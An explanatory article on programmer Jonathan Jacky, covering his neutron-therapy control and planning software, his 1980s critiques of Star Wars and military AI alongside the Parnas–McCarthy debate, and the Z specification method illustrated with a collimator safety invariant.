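# Jonathan Jacky: radiation therapy programmer and critic of military computing

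## Who is Jonathan Jacky?

Jonathan Jacky is a retired research scientist and programmer whose career was mostly at the University of Washington in Seattle, much of it spent writing software for treating cancer with radiation. Jacky wrote *The Way of Z* (1997), a textbook on using mathematics to describe software, and ran the project that gave the university's neutron therapy machine a new control program in 1999. Between 1985 and 1987, Jacky also published articles against missile-defence software and artificial intelligence in weapons. Jacky's home page, revised in 2023, still lists those articles alongside the medical work.

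Radiation machines and missile defences both depend on safety-critical software, which is software whose failure can injure or kill people. Such software can fail without crashing. A program can run smoothly and still aim a beam at healthy tissue, or give a dose so low that the tumour survives. Jacky worked with this kind of software every day at a hospital while arguing in public about what the military could expect from it.

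### From physiology to programming

Jacky trained as a biologist. An old resume that Jacky kept online lists a bachelor's degree in biology and engineering from the California Institute of Technology (1968 to 1972) and a doctorate in physiology and biophysics from the University of Washington (1972 to 1977). The dissertation, listed in Jacky's *Bibliography*, was about how infant primates breathe during sleep when they inhale carbon dioxide. Jacky then spent three years as a research fellow in pediatrics. Some papers from that time are about building instruments, including a programmable gas mixer that changed a gas's concentration over time.

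In 1980 Jacky moved to the university's Radiation Oncology Department as a scientific programmer. He became a systems programmer there in 1982, a research assistant professor in 1984, and a research scientist in 1991, and he stayed until 2002.

### The neutron machine

The university ordered its Clinical Neutron Therapy System (CNTS) in 1980, the year Jacky joined the department. The National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, had awarded contracts for neutron therapy programmes to four medical centres in 1979. According to Dorman and Emery's *The University of Washington Clinical Cyclotron*, the Swedish firm Scanditronix won the $4.7 million order in February 1980 and delivered the cyclotron in April 1983; the first beam reached the target that June, and the first patient was treated on 19 October 1984. Jacky co-wrote *Installation of the Cyclotron Based Clinical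 Neutron Therapy System in Seattle* with Risler, Eenmaa and three others. The paper, published in May 1984, introduced the installation to other cyclotron engineers.

Neutrons carry no electric charge, so an accelerator cannot push them directly. The machine instead accelerates protons and uses them to knock neutrons out of a metal. *Technical Description of the Clinical Neutron Therapy System* (Risler and Jacky, 1990) describes the process. An electric arc turns hydrogen gas into protons at the centre of the cyclotron. An electromagnet with a 90-ton steel yoke bends their path into a circle, and an alternating electric field accelerates them four times per turn. The circle's radius R follows from p/q = BR, where p is the proton's momentum, q its charge and B the magnetic field. The radius therefore grows as the protons gain momentum, and their path becomes a spiral. Each turn adds roughly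 113,000 electron volts, so the protons take about 440 turns to reach 50 million.

At that energy the protons leave the cyclotron and travel to the treatment head, where they strike a piece of beryllium. The beryllium nuclei break up into neutrons and charged fragments. The fragments stop within the target assembly, while the neutrons pass through towards the patient.

Doctors accept all this machinery because neutrons do a different kind of damage from x-rays. Inside the body they set protons and heavier particles moving, and these deposit their energy over very short distances. Viscariello, Greer and colleagues (2021) report in *Comparisons of 3-Dimensional Conformal and Intensity-Modulated Neutron Therapy* that neutrons cause 2.7 times as many double-strand breaks in DNA as the same dose of high-energy x-rays. This helps against tumours that resist x-rays, and at Seattle the most common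 of these are salivary gland tumours of the head and neck. Neutrons also damage healthy tissue, so when a tumour reaches the base of the skull, the Seattle doctors sometimes deliberately give part of it less than the desired dose to spare the brain.

So the shape of the beam matters a great deal. In the CNTS, a leaf collimator shapes it with 40 movable metal leaves, which slide in from the sides and leave an opening that matches the outline of the tumour. Viscariello and colleagues say the leaves are accurate to within 2 millimetres.

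*A Control System for a Radiation Therapy Machine* (Jacky, Risler and colleagues, 2001) points out that the collimator has no field-shaping parts other than its leaves, and that staff cannot attach shielding blocks by hand. A computer must drive the leaves into place even for a plain square opening. Treating patients with an unshaped beam would cause unacceptable complications, so there is no manual mode to fall back on, and the hospital cannot treat anyone without a working computer.

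The machine is still in use. Lehnert (2026), in *Neutron Dosimetry and Intensity Modulated Neutron Therapy (IMNT)*, reports that the facility has treated more than 3,500 patients since 1984 and delivers over 98% of its scheduled beams. Since October 2022 the staff have also used intensity-modulated treatment, which builds up the dose from a series of different leaf openings. Between 90 and 95% of patients now receive it, so treatment relies more on the leaves than it did when Jacky started. The facility is the only one in the United States that treats patients with fast neutrons. A flyer in Lehnert's slides calls it the last in the world, but the University of Washington's *UW Medical Cyclotron Facility* page counts one other.

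### Planning software

During treatment planning, staff work out where the 40 leaves should go. They use a program to place simulated beams on a model of the patient's anatomy, and the program calculates the dose each part of the body would receive. The result is a set of treatment fields, each a prescribed beam setup with its own shape, angle and dose.

Much of Jacky's work in the 1980s was on such programs, usually with a colleague, Ira Kalet. They published a description of a planning system in 1982. In 1986 and 1987 they wrote about object-oriented programming, a style, then still fairly new, that bundles data with the procedures that act on it. They worked out a way to follow it in standard Pascal, which has no built-in support for it. Kalet, Jacky and others worked on a later planning system, Prism, through the 1990s. They first reported on it in 1991 and were still issuing new versions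 of the manuals in 2000.

At Seattle the planning program was unusually closely linked to the treatment machine. Jacky and colleagues report that the only way to get a field into the control system was to transfer it from the planning program. A therapist at the console could select a field but could not type one in or edit it, and the department had kept to this rule since the machine began operating. The rule prevents typing errors, which matters because every field includes 40 leaf positions. But a planning error can reach the collimator unless the people who review the plan catch it. The planning program is therefore safety-critical by the definition above, even though it never switches on a beam. In 1990 Jacky and Cheryl White published a paper on how to test a planning program.

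Jacky also tried to make planning software portable between hospitals. As chair of a National Cancer Institute task group, Jacky helped design a common set of routines that planning programs at different centres could call. Jacky then wrote the C version and ran programs with it in Seattle and at other research centres. A later project, finished by December 2001, sent beam settings from Prism to treatment machines in DICOM-RT, an industry-standard format for radiotherapy data.

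Jacky's medical work also involved artificial intelligence. In 1987, the year of Jacky's longest piece against military AI, Kalet and Jacky published a paper on "knowledge-based" simulation for radiation planning. Jacky also co-wrote a 1995 evaluation of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists, and a 1997 study that compared a computer tool with human experts at marking out the region to irradiate. Jacky was therefore familiar with AI techniques and opposed their use in weapons without opposing every use of them.

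### Control programs, testing tools and teaching

Around 1990, Jacky's publications shift from planning software to control software, which moves the leaves and allows the beam to turn on. The manufacturer had supplied the original control system. Jacky was responsible for its replacement, from specification to staff training, and the new system went into use in July 1999.

Jacky then taught an intensive introduction to computer science for a year (2000 to 2001) at The Evergreen State College in Olympia, Washington. The course covered programming, the Linux operating system and networks, and included seminars on the social and economic side of computing. Jacky later taught Python programming in the University of Washington's continuing education courses.

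In 2002 Jacky left radiation oncology for the university's Department of Orthopaedics and Sports Medicine, and also became senior software architect at the company Modeled Computation. One job there was to examine written specifications for web services. Jacky rewrote them as models a computer could execute, ran the models through interesting scenarios, and reported the omissions and contradictions that turned up.

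The same idea underlies the later book *Model-based Software Testing and Analysis*, which Jacky wrote with several co-authors. In model-based testing, a programmer writes a small, simplified program that captures what the real one is allowed to do. A tool then generates sequences of actions from this model and checks whether the real program responds as the model predicts. A model of a cash machine, for instance, might allow a withdrawal only after a correct PIN, and the tool would try many orders of events to find one where the real machine pays out without it. The book uses the NModel toolkit. Jacky followed it with PyModel, a similar tool for Python, and the publications database entry *Jonathan Jacky* dates the paper on it to July 2011.

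Jacky also wrote signal-processing and control software for magnetic resonance force microscopy, a technique that forms images by measuring the weak magnetic forces between a sample and a tiny magnet. The home pages give no dates for this work, but he probably did it while working in orthopaedics, since the old resume, which ends when that job began, does not list it.

By October 2013 Jacky was back in radiation oncology and working on a third control system for the same machine. This one used EPICS, a set of software tools common at large particle accelerators. In a talk that month, *EPICS-based Control System for a Radiation Therapy Machine*, Jacky quoted warnings from EPICS developers against relying on it for safety-critical work. Jacky's team went ahead, but used only a small subset of the tools' features and kept separate hardware that could shut off the beam. The new system was not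 yet treating patients. Papers on the therapy machine's safety followed in 2015 and 2016. The older of Jacky's two home pages says that Jacky retired from the university in 2022.

### The military projects and their critics

Two US programmes from 1983 provoked Jacky's public writing. One was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's project to defend the country against nuclear missiles, which newspapers nicknamed "Star Wars". Jacky describes it as space-based in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*. Its computers would have had to detect an attack, track the missiles and direct weapons at them within minutes.

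The Strategic Computing Program was a separate effort by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and ran until 1993. It aimed to develop machine intelligence for military applications. The planners chose three initial applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) brought together people in the field who had doubts about such plans. Computer scientists in California started it in 1981 because they were concerned about the role of computers in nuclear war. It later took up other issues, such as privacy, and dissolved in 2013. Jacky published some work through CPSR. With Doug Schuler, Jacky edited *DIAC-87* (1989), a volume on the directions and implications of advanced computing, and introduced a special section on computing and social responsibility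 in the journal *Communications of the ACM* the same year.

Jacky's first article on SDI appeared in *The Atlantic Monthly* in June 1985, when the neutron machine had been treating patients for eight months. Jacky's experience by then consisted of several years of writing planning programs and a close view of a machine that could not treat anyone without its computer. The machine ran the manufacturer's control software, and Jacky's own was still fourteen years away.

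## How did Jacky come to write about military computing, and what was the argument?

On the web page that collects his military writings, Jacky says he wrote them to explain, and argue against, proposals to develop artificial intelligence for weapons. He does not say there what started his interest. His hospital work is an obvious possible source, since someone who writes dose-calculation programs has good reason to think about software that can kill, but that is a guess.

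Neither the Therac-25 accidents nor Jacky's work with formal methods could have prompted the *Atlantic* article. The Therac-25 was a radiation machine whose faulty software contributed to fatal overdoses. Its first known accident happened in June 1985, the month the article appeared, so Jacky had already written the piece. The work with formal methods came years later.

### Jacky and CPSR

Jacky's links with CPSR are easier to trace. Its newsletter published Jacky's second piece in autumn 1985, and its executive director, Gary Chapman, co-edited the 1987 book that contains the third. In March 1987 a call for papers by Schuler (1987), *Directions and Implications of Advanced Computing*, announced a CPSR symposium in Seattle that July. It listed Jacky as one of two people to contact and as a member of the programme committee, alongside well-known computer scientists such as Herbert Simon and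 Terry Winograd. The symposium was CPSR's first research conference, according to the publisher's description of *Directions and Implications of Advanced Computing (DIAC-87)*, the book of its papers.

The call does not list Jacky as an officer of CPSR or its Seattle chapter. The earliest of these links dates from a few months after the *Atlantic* article, so it is unclear whether Jacky took up the subject because of CPSR or became involved with CPSR because of the article.

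In *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, a history of CPSR, Finn and DuPont (2020) describe an early disagreement among members over whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted technical arguments, especially about the limits of computers. This approach set CPSR apart from other anti-nuclear groups. It also gave members some authority, because they were questioning their own profession's products and sometimes lost research contracts for doing so.

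The organisers of the Seattle symposium, by contrast, called attempts to separate science from policy "unrealistic" and asked for papers on ethics and research funding as well as on the practical limits of automated war. Jacky's writing moved in the same direction, from explaining software problems in 1985 to describing research politics in 1987.

### The *Atlantic* article

"The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute" reported on SDI and, by Jacky's later description, explained artificial intelligence and the problems of software reliability to non-specialists. It also covered what Jacky calls the "wide-eyed claims and predictions" people were making for AI. The missile-defence plans did include AI. In the same month, an officer told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I*, that SDI pushed battle management as far as it could go, and named AI among the technologies involved.

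Jacky believes this article was the first to tell readers of the popular press about SDI's software problem. The journal *Science* had raised it a little earlier, on 19 April 1985. According to the *Science* passage, which Ralston (1988) quotes in *Star Wars*, the system would need as many as 100 million lines of error-free code for a network of computers capable of up to a trillion operations per second. An official at the Office of Naval Research added, half joking, that nobody wanted a few bad lines to set off a nuclear weapon.

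But *Science* is written mainly for scientists, and Jacky's claim is about the popular press. *Science for the People*, a magazine for politically active scientists, ran an article on military computing in its March/April 1985 issue, but it was about the Strategic Computing Program. The physicist Herbert Lin wrote about SDI software in *Technology Review* in July. In December he warned in *Scientific American*, in "The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense", that reliable software for such a system might be impossible. None of these articles disproves Jacky's belief, though an earlier newspaper article still could.

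### Parnas's case against the software

On 28 June 1985 David Parnas resigned from the panel advising the SDI office on battle-management computing. He was a much more awkward critic for the Pentagon than a hospital programmer. He had worked for more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft, and The New York Times (1985) reported that he was still a consultant to the Navy and did not object to weapons development in general. He submitted eight short essays with his resignation. They set out the software argument in detail and were later published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

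Parnas began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A slightly heavier load bends a bridge slightly more, so engineers can test some loads and trust the results for the ones in between. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change in its input can send it down a completely different path, so engineers may learn nothing about one case from a successful test of a similar one. Computer chips have many states too, but unlike programs, they consist largely of copies of small circuits that manufacturers can test exhaustively.

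Programmers work around this by trial and error. They release software once the rate of new errors has fallen to a level managers will accept, and they fix the remaining errors as users find them. The military did the same. Parnas described debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam, and programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter.

Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test SDI, and a real one would be over before anyone could correct the code. Nobody could specify exactly what the software had to do, either. To tell a warhead from a decoy, a program needs assumptions about what each looks like to a sensor. The enemy could change how both looked on the day of battle, so a program could follow its specification perfectly and still fail because the specification was wrong.

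Backup systems would not have solved this. Parnas had seen software cope with broken parts only when four conditions held: past experience showed which failures were likely, the parts failed rarely and independently, the system had capacity to spare, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm. A missile attack meets none of these conditions. An enemy chooses when to attack and destroys several parts at once, when the computers are busiest and a late answer is useless.

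Better programming methods would help, but not enough. Parnas had led a Navy project, begun in 1977, to rebuild an existing aircraft program with the best methods academics could offer. The Navy expected it to take two to four years, but it was still going in 1985. The project had shown that careful specification was possible but depended heavily on experience with similar systems, and nobody had experience with a system like SDI.

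Parnas was equally doubtful about AI. He admired some programs that solved problems once thought to need human intelligence, but found no common technique in them that SDI could use. He distrusted the rule-based programs of the time, which developers built by questioning experts and encoding their rules of thumb. Whenever a rule failed, the developers added another, until nobody could predict what the program would do. For SDI, there might not even be experts to question, because perhaps nobody could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

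Mathematical proof of correctness looked more promising, but the proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Smith, CPSR's first president, similarly compared proven programs of several hundred lines with the estimated 10 million or more lines needed for SDI. Proofs have since covered much larger programs, so that part of the argument is now weaker. Parnas's other objection does not depend on program size. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody knew what the specification for SDI should be.

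### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of artificial intelligence and of methods for proving programs correct, thought the critics were passing off politics as computer science. McCarthy (1985) drafted a letter about it on 31 July, leaving the recipient's name blank. His working notes from the same week, *Computing for SDI* (1985), name Parnas and CPSR as the people to answer and list "Atlantic" next to Parnas and Lin, probably referring to Jacky's article. McCarthy also argued in public that September, in a contribution on SDI to the online digest RISKS Forum (*RISKS-1.10*, 1985).

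McCarthy mainly argued that no principle of computer science limits how long a correct program can be. In *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft in his files, he made this point against the computer scientist Anthony Ralston, who had told *Science* that there was no foreseeable prospect of writing 10 million or 100 million correct lines. McCarthy was right that no such principle exists, and the size estimates were unreliable. An official study had estimated 6 to 10 million instructions, far below the 100 million in *Science*, and McCarthy wrote in his notes that one number was as good or bad as another while the design was unknown. His argument answers Ralston well but is much weaker against Parnas, who said that his own argument did not depend on the size of the program.

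McCarthy cited the telephone network as evidence. AT&T's electronic switching software had 50 million lines and 14,000 interconnections, against an estimated 4,500 for SDI, and according to the draft letter it worked from the moment the company switched it on. (The program's size is given in the notes as only about 10 million instructions.) The comparison shows that huge programs can work, but telephone callers are not trying to defeat the exchange. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, compared SDI with telephone switching, chess programs, the space shuttle, nuclear power plants and fighter jets. Each shared some of SDI's difficulties, such as strict deadlines or an intelligent opponent, but only SDI had them all.

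McCarthy also denied that testing the system would require a nuclear war. Engineers could prove parts of the program correct, have a computer check the proofs, and simulate battles more complex and stressful than any real attack. Simulation would catch many errors, especially those that appear under heavy load. It would be a weaker test of how the system handled surprises, because a simulated attack contains only the tricks its designers have thought of. McCarthy was aware of this difficulty and wrote in the notes that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainty about enemy weapons.

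His best argument, which takes up a single line of the notes, is that a defence does not have to be perfect to deter. An attacker who expects to lose many missiles, without knowing which, may decide not to launch. The attacker's own decoys would also rely on software that is hard to debug. Parnas was judging SDI against President Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". A defence that only complicates an attack can tolerate many more errors, but Reagan had not offered the public that kind of defence.

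### The debate at MIT

In 1985 CPSR organized a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on whether anyone could meet the computing requirements of Star Wars. Jacky attended and reported on it for *The CPSR Newsletter*. *The New York Times* and other national papers also covered the event, but Jacky says his report includes more of what the speakers said and how the audience responded.

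Parnas spoke against the project with Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated ideas about computers. Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, who had stayed on the panel that Parnas left, spoke for it. The moderator, Michael Dertouzos, opened by outlining the system. The audience laughed when he said that its computers would keep a "consistent distributed database" of missile tracks. Such a database would be hard to keep consistent because computers spread across a battle zone need time to agree with one another, and some would be under attack.

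According to Bowyer's *Video Review*, Parnas argued that SDI would leave the United States weaker, and that nobody could know it would work when needed. He said people should be as confident in it as they are that their car will start when they turn the key. Weizenbaum argued that nobody can write software for a system whose specifications cannot be known in advance. When Cohen cited the space shuttle as an example of large, complex software that worked, Parnas replied that NASA can postpone a launch, but a president cannot ring the Soviet Union and ask it to postpone a war.

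Seitz drew on the panel's Eastport report, which held that the feasibility of the software depended much more on the system's architecture (how designers divide up the work and connect the parts) than on programming methods. Seitz proposed a hierarchy in which local groups of sensors and weapons would handle most of the work and pass summaries upwards. The structure of the software would follow the physical layout, so engineers could build and test each module separately. Cohen suggested that the software's size might even become an advantage.

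Loosely connected parts are easier to test, and one can fail without bringing down the rest, which partly meets Parnas's conditions for surviving breakdowns. But a decentralised design does not help if every module is built on the same wrong assumption about enemy decoys. Parnas told a Senate subcommittee that his criticisms applied to decentralised designs as well, according to the news report *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. Cohen and Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, vigorously disputed his case.

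Bowyer, who later used the debate to teach students about safety-critical software, thinks that Parnas won on the technical question. In his simplified version, Parnas says "We can't test it" and Seitz answers "We can build it." That seems fair, because Seitz had a good answer to the problem of complexity but a much weaker one to the question of how anyone would know that the finished system worked.

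The argument continued in *Science* the following summer, with contributions from Lin and from Parnas (1986) under the title *Star Wars Software*. Cohen and Seitz (1986) replied under the same title and accused both men of pursuing their own crusades. In response to Lin, who had questioned deterrence as a goal, they pointed out that the word appears only three times in the Eastport report. They wrote that the panel's job was to examine technical and management questions, and that the system's design would have to follow national policy once the government had settled it. That is a reasonable defence of the report, but it leaves the case for feasibility incomplete. A shield for whole cities needs far better software than one meant to make an attacker hesitate, so nobody could say how reliable the software had to be until the government chose between them.

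### The chapter on Strategic Computing

Jacky's longest piece on the subject appeared in 1987 in *Computers in Battle*, edited by David Bellin and Chapman. Other contributors covered SDI, and Jacky wrote about the Strategic Computing Program. According to Jacky's summary, the chapter begins with DARPA's history and its central role in launching American computer science research. It then describes the tensions that arose when a "formerly benevolent sponsor of generic research became militant and politicized". It also reports criticism of the programme and its defenders' responses. In the summary, Jacky describes Pentagon officials as blustering and sympathetic computer scientists as evasive.

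Finn and DuPont give a less heated account of the same tension. DARPA's managers wanted to fund the next generation of computing, and included the military applications to satisfy generals and justify the spending to Congress. Many computer scientists supported the programme because it could shape their field for decades, but CPSR's leaders feared that influence. In 1984 three of them had argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, can act inappropriately in situations nobody anticipated, and so should not make decisions that could lead to devastation.

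Some people in AI were also uneasy about the forecasts that Jacky criticised. At a panel discussion printed in AI Magazine (1985), the chair asked whether business and the military expected too much of AI, and how far researchers were to blame. The chair feared an "AI winter", a collapse in funding after AI failed to meet expectations.

Parnas had also attacked military research funding, but mainly for being badly managed. He wrote that the officials who awarded the money often did not understand what they were buying, and that every member of the SDI panel stood to profit if the programme continued. He thought it wrong to keep up a pretence about missile defence just because it might pay for some good research. Jacky's objection was more political and concerned what military sponsors wanted from the field. In late 1985 a petition among Berkeley computer scientists, the *Statement on Star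 Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, combined the two kinds of objection and called SDI "technically dubious and politically unwise".

In *Computer enhancements of warfare*, Jacky (1989) recommended *Computers in Battle* to an online military discussion group. He called the book "quite partisan" but extremely thoroughly researched, and warned that some readers might find it too political. He added, with a smiley, that his own chapter was of course beautifully written.

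### What became of the two programmes

Strategic Computing cost about $1 billion, by Finn and DuPont's account, and fell well short of the broad machine intelligence that DARPA set out to create. AI has since advanced far beyond anything the programme produced, and armed forces now use it. The forecasts of the 1980s were therefore wrong mainly about timing. Reliability is a separate question, because a very capable system can still fail in ways its users cannot predict.

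SDI cost $22 billion over eight years, but nobody ever built the shield, so there was never a complete system that could show whether Parnas and Jacky were right about the software. Some of Reagan's supporters argue that SDI succeeded anyway, because the Soviet Union strained itself trying to respond.

By 2002, Bowyer reports, missile-defence planners were preparing for a handful of warheads from a small hostile state, or an accidental launch by Russia or China, instead of tens of thousands of Soviet warheads. A defence against so few can have plenty of spare capacity, one of the conditions Parnas had found missing. Even so, only 6 of 20 attempts over about 15 years to hit a target directly had succeeded, and none had involved serious evasion by the target.

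Uncertainty about the enemy also remained a problem. The engineer Nira Schwartz accused the contractor TRW of exaggerating how well its software could tell warheads from decoys. A review team concluded that the programs were well designed and worked properly, provided the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys the enemy would use.

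## What does "The Way of Z" teach?

Jacky's textbook, "The Way of Z", teaches programmers to use simple mathematics to write specifications for systems they understand, unlike SDI, for which Parnas had argued nobody could write a reliable specification. Some of the book's examples come from the neutron machine.

### The book and its readers

In its description of *The Way of Z*, Cambridge University Press recommends the book to experienced professionals and serious students of programming. The book includes exercises with solutions and assumes no knowledge of Z, a notation for formal specifications based on logic and set theory.

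Jacky's contents page for *The Way of Z* lists 28 chapters in five parts. The book opens with the case for formal methods, introduces Z through small examples, then explains the notation piece by piece. Ten chapters of case studies follow, including a text processor, a graphical user interface and the eight queens puzzle, in which a player must place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. One chapter covers rule-based programming, the AI technique that Parnas distrusted. The last part explains how to turn a Z specification into working code, with examples in C.

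The radiation therapy machine appears several times. Chapter 6 describes its control console, and chapter 22, *Safety-critical protection system*, specifies the software that permits the beam to turn on. In chapter 23, *Modelling large systems*, Jacky builds a description of a system with hundreds of variables from smaller parts.

Jacky argues for all this in the second chapter, *Why Use Formal Methods?*. Jacky claims that software is no harder by nature than other kinds of engineering. Programmers get into trouble because they think they can write a program first and understand it later, by running tests and watching what happens to users. Parnas had blamed the same trial and error on software's huge number of states. The two views are compatible if programmers can understand a program without testing it state by state.

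Formal methods are supposed to make that possible. In the opening chapter, *Formal methods*, Jacky defines them as methods that use formulas, and a formula as anything whose syntax a computer can check. By this definition every program is a formula, so Jacky finds it odd that programmers talk about formality as if it were optional. The third chapter, *Formal methods and project management*, extends the idea to the specification, which describes a program's behaviour, and the design, which describes its internal structure. If programmers write these as formulas too, they can check them by calculation and proof. Jacky recommends the approach mainly for problems too hard to solve by intuition or too new to solve by adapting an old program.

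### States and operations

Researchers at Oxford University developed Z in the 1980s with companies including IBM. Jacky explains in the fourth chapter, *What is Z?*, that a Z model usually consists of state variables and operations that change them. A state variable is a named quantity, such as the position of a leaf or whether the beam is on. The values of all the variables at one moment make up the system's state.

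Z groups its formulas into named blocks called schemas. Lecture slides from the University of Washington divide these into static and dynamic schemas. A static schema describes the states a system can occupy and its invariants, which are conditions that must be true in every state the system can reach. A dynamic schema describes an operation's inputs and outputs and how the state changes.

One invariant from the therapy machine requires every leaf to be within tolerance of its prescribed position whenever the beam is on. The formula and numbers below are a simplified illustration, not an extract from the book. They assume a collimator with three leaves and a tolerance of 2 millimetres:

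beam = on ⇒ (∀ i : 1..3 • |actual(i) − prescribed(i)| ≤ 2)

The arrow means "if … then", and ∀ means "for every". The vertical bars give the size of a difference without its sign. In words, if the beam is on, then for every leaf from 1 to 3, the actual and prescribed positions differ by at most 2 millimetres.

| Leaf | Prescribed (mm) | Actual (mm) | Difference (mm) | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
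| 1 | 40 | 41 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 55 | 55 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 62 | 57 | 5 | No |

Leaf 3 is out of tolerance, so the part of the formula after the arrow is false. If the beam is on, the part before the arrow is true. An "if … then" formula is false in exactly this case, so the state is unsafe. Turning off the beam makes the whole formula true, even though leaf 3 is still out of tolerance, because the rule restricts the leaves only while the beam is on. Moving leaf 3 to 61 millimetres would also make the formula true, whether the beam was on or off.

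The model also needs operations. A precondition describes the states in which an operation can begin, and a postcondition describes the state after it ends. Four operations are enough for the three-leaf machine:

| Operation | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Turn beam on | Beam off, every leaf within 2 mm | Beam on, nothing else changed |
| Turn beam off | Beam on | Beam off, nothing else changed |
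| Move a leaf | Beam off | Leaf in new position, beam still off |
| Select a field | Beam off | New prescribed positions, beam still off |

### The safety argument

Suppose the machine starts with the beam off. The invariant is then true, so the initial state is safe.

Turning the beam off, moving a leaf and selecting a field all end with the beam off, so they end in a safe state too. The beam can turn on only when every leaf is within tolerance, and turning it on doesn't move the leaves or change the prescription. Every leaf is therefore still within tolerance when the beam comes on, so the invariant holds.

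Each operation that starts in a safe state therefore ends in one. Since the machine starts in a safe state, it is still safe after one operation, after two, and so on, and can never reach an unsafe state.

This method works however many states the system has. If each of 40 leaves could stop in just 100 positions, there would be 10<sup>80</sup> possible arrangements, too many to test. The argument covers them all because its formulas contain variables instead of particular positions. A real machine has many more than four operations, but Jacky and colleagues call checking them one by one "tedious but quite feasible".

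The argument can also expose a design error when it fails. Suppose a programmer forgets the precondition for selecting a field, so that a therapist can select one while the beam is on. Leaf 3 is at 61 millimetres, close to its prescribed 62, when the therapist selects a new field that prescribes 30. The beam is now on with the leaf 31 millimetres out of place. Anyone checking this operation against the invariant would discover that the design lacks an interlock, a mechanism that keeps the beam off unless set conditions hold. On the real machine, therapists cannot select a new field while the beam is on.

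*Specifying a Safety-Critical Control System in Z* (Jacky, 1992) describes an earlier method for working out such interlocks directly. The method starts from the safety conditions and calculates what must be true before each operation. These conditions are usually stricter than the preconditions from the ordinary Z calculation.

### Why the code is not enough

Jacky and colleagues point out that even if an analyst without a specification could, with great effort, work out from the code every state a program can reach, this would not show whether those states are safe. The faulty program in the last example can reach a state with the beam on and a leaf 31 millimetres out of place, and nothing in its code marks that state as a mistake. To find the mistake, the analyst needs a separate description of the safe states and must check that it includes every state the program can reach.

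People who look for bugs automatically still face the same problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that breaks a program's implicit rules, or invariants. Such bugs rarely cause failures that automated tools detect, such as crashes. A tool can detect a misplaced leaf only if someone has specified where the leaf should be.

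A separate specification can be wrong. If a typing error changes the tolerance from 2 millimetres to 20, the proof for the three-leaf machine still holds, and the machine can still treat a patient with a badly shaped beam. The specification can also be incomplete. A worn motor could let a leaf slip while the beam is on, but none of the four operations describes that, so the proof does not cover it.

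The code may also depart from a good specification. In *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026), Hillel Wayne, who teaches the specification language TLA+, warns that a correct design does not guarantee correct code. Programmers can reduce this risk by keeping the code close to the specification. Jacky and Unger (1994) described a program with a table of operations in which each entry had the name of a Z schema. They wrote a separate Pascal procedure or function for each entry, so a reader could compare it with the matching schema. They also derived some of the remaining code mathematically.

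### How reviewers received it

Cambridge, the book's publisher, quotes favourable reviews, as publishers usually do. R. H. Banach could not imagine a better book for persuading a "sceptical hacker" that formal methods have real value. In *New Scientist*, Harold Thimbleby wrote that most books on Z emphasise the mathematics, while Jacky's made Z relevant and accessible to all programmers. Thimbleby thought it ideal for first- or second-year students, but the *Computer Journal*'s reviewer thought it especially good for more advanced ones.

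Critics of Z had complaints that apply to any book about it. *Programmer's Bookshelf*, a magazine column about another Z textbook, counted more than 90 symbols, most of them hard to remember and missing from normal typefaces. Jacky's first appendix is a glossary that makes the symbols easier to look up. Times Higher Education's *Critical burden of being correct* called formal notations too difficult for most working software engineers. It also said that nobody had ever proved a complex system correct by developing it formally from its specification, and that doing so was generally infeasible.

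### What formal methods cost

The usual objection to formal methods is that they are too expensive. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne (2019) found that programmers mostly answered that question by citing cost or saying that a website is not an aeroplane. He thought these answers were partly true but did not explain much. He separated formal specification, which means writing precise requirements, from formal verification, which means proving that something is correct.

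That distinction helps Jacky's case, because most of the book is about specification. The leaf rule takes one line to write, but proving that thousands of lines of C obey it takes far more work. A team can write the specification and use it to find design errors while proving little or nothing about the code. Hall reported in *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* that formal techniques had brought considerable benefits in industry, although adopting them did not guarantee success.

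Fully verifying code did take a lot of work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) cites seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

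The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude replaced these tests with proofs that the compiled test programs would exit normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

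Nobody has to read all those lines to trust them, because a small program called a proof checker examines every step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal job for AI, because the checker rejects any nonsense the model writes and the model must try again. Proofs have therefore become much cheaper since Jacky wrote the book, and the old objection about cost is now much weaker.

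Anthropic's proofs cover only single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor, and they do not rule out other kinds of bug in the libraries. The processor restriction is already loosening. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reported a proof covering the complete run of a Linux program on x86, a more widely used type of processor that is harder to model.

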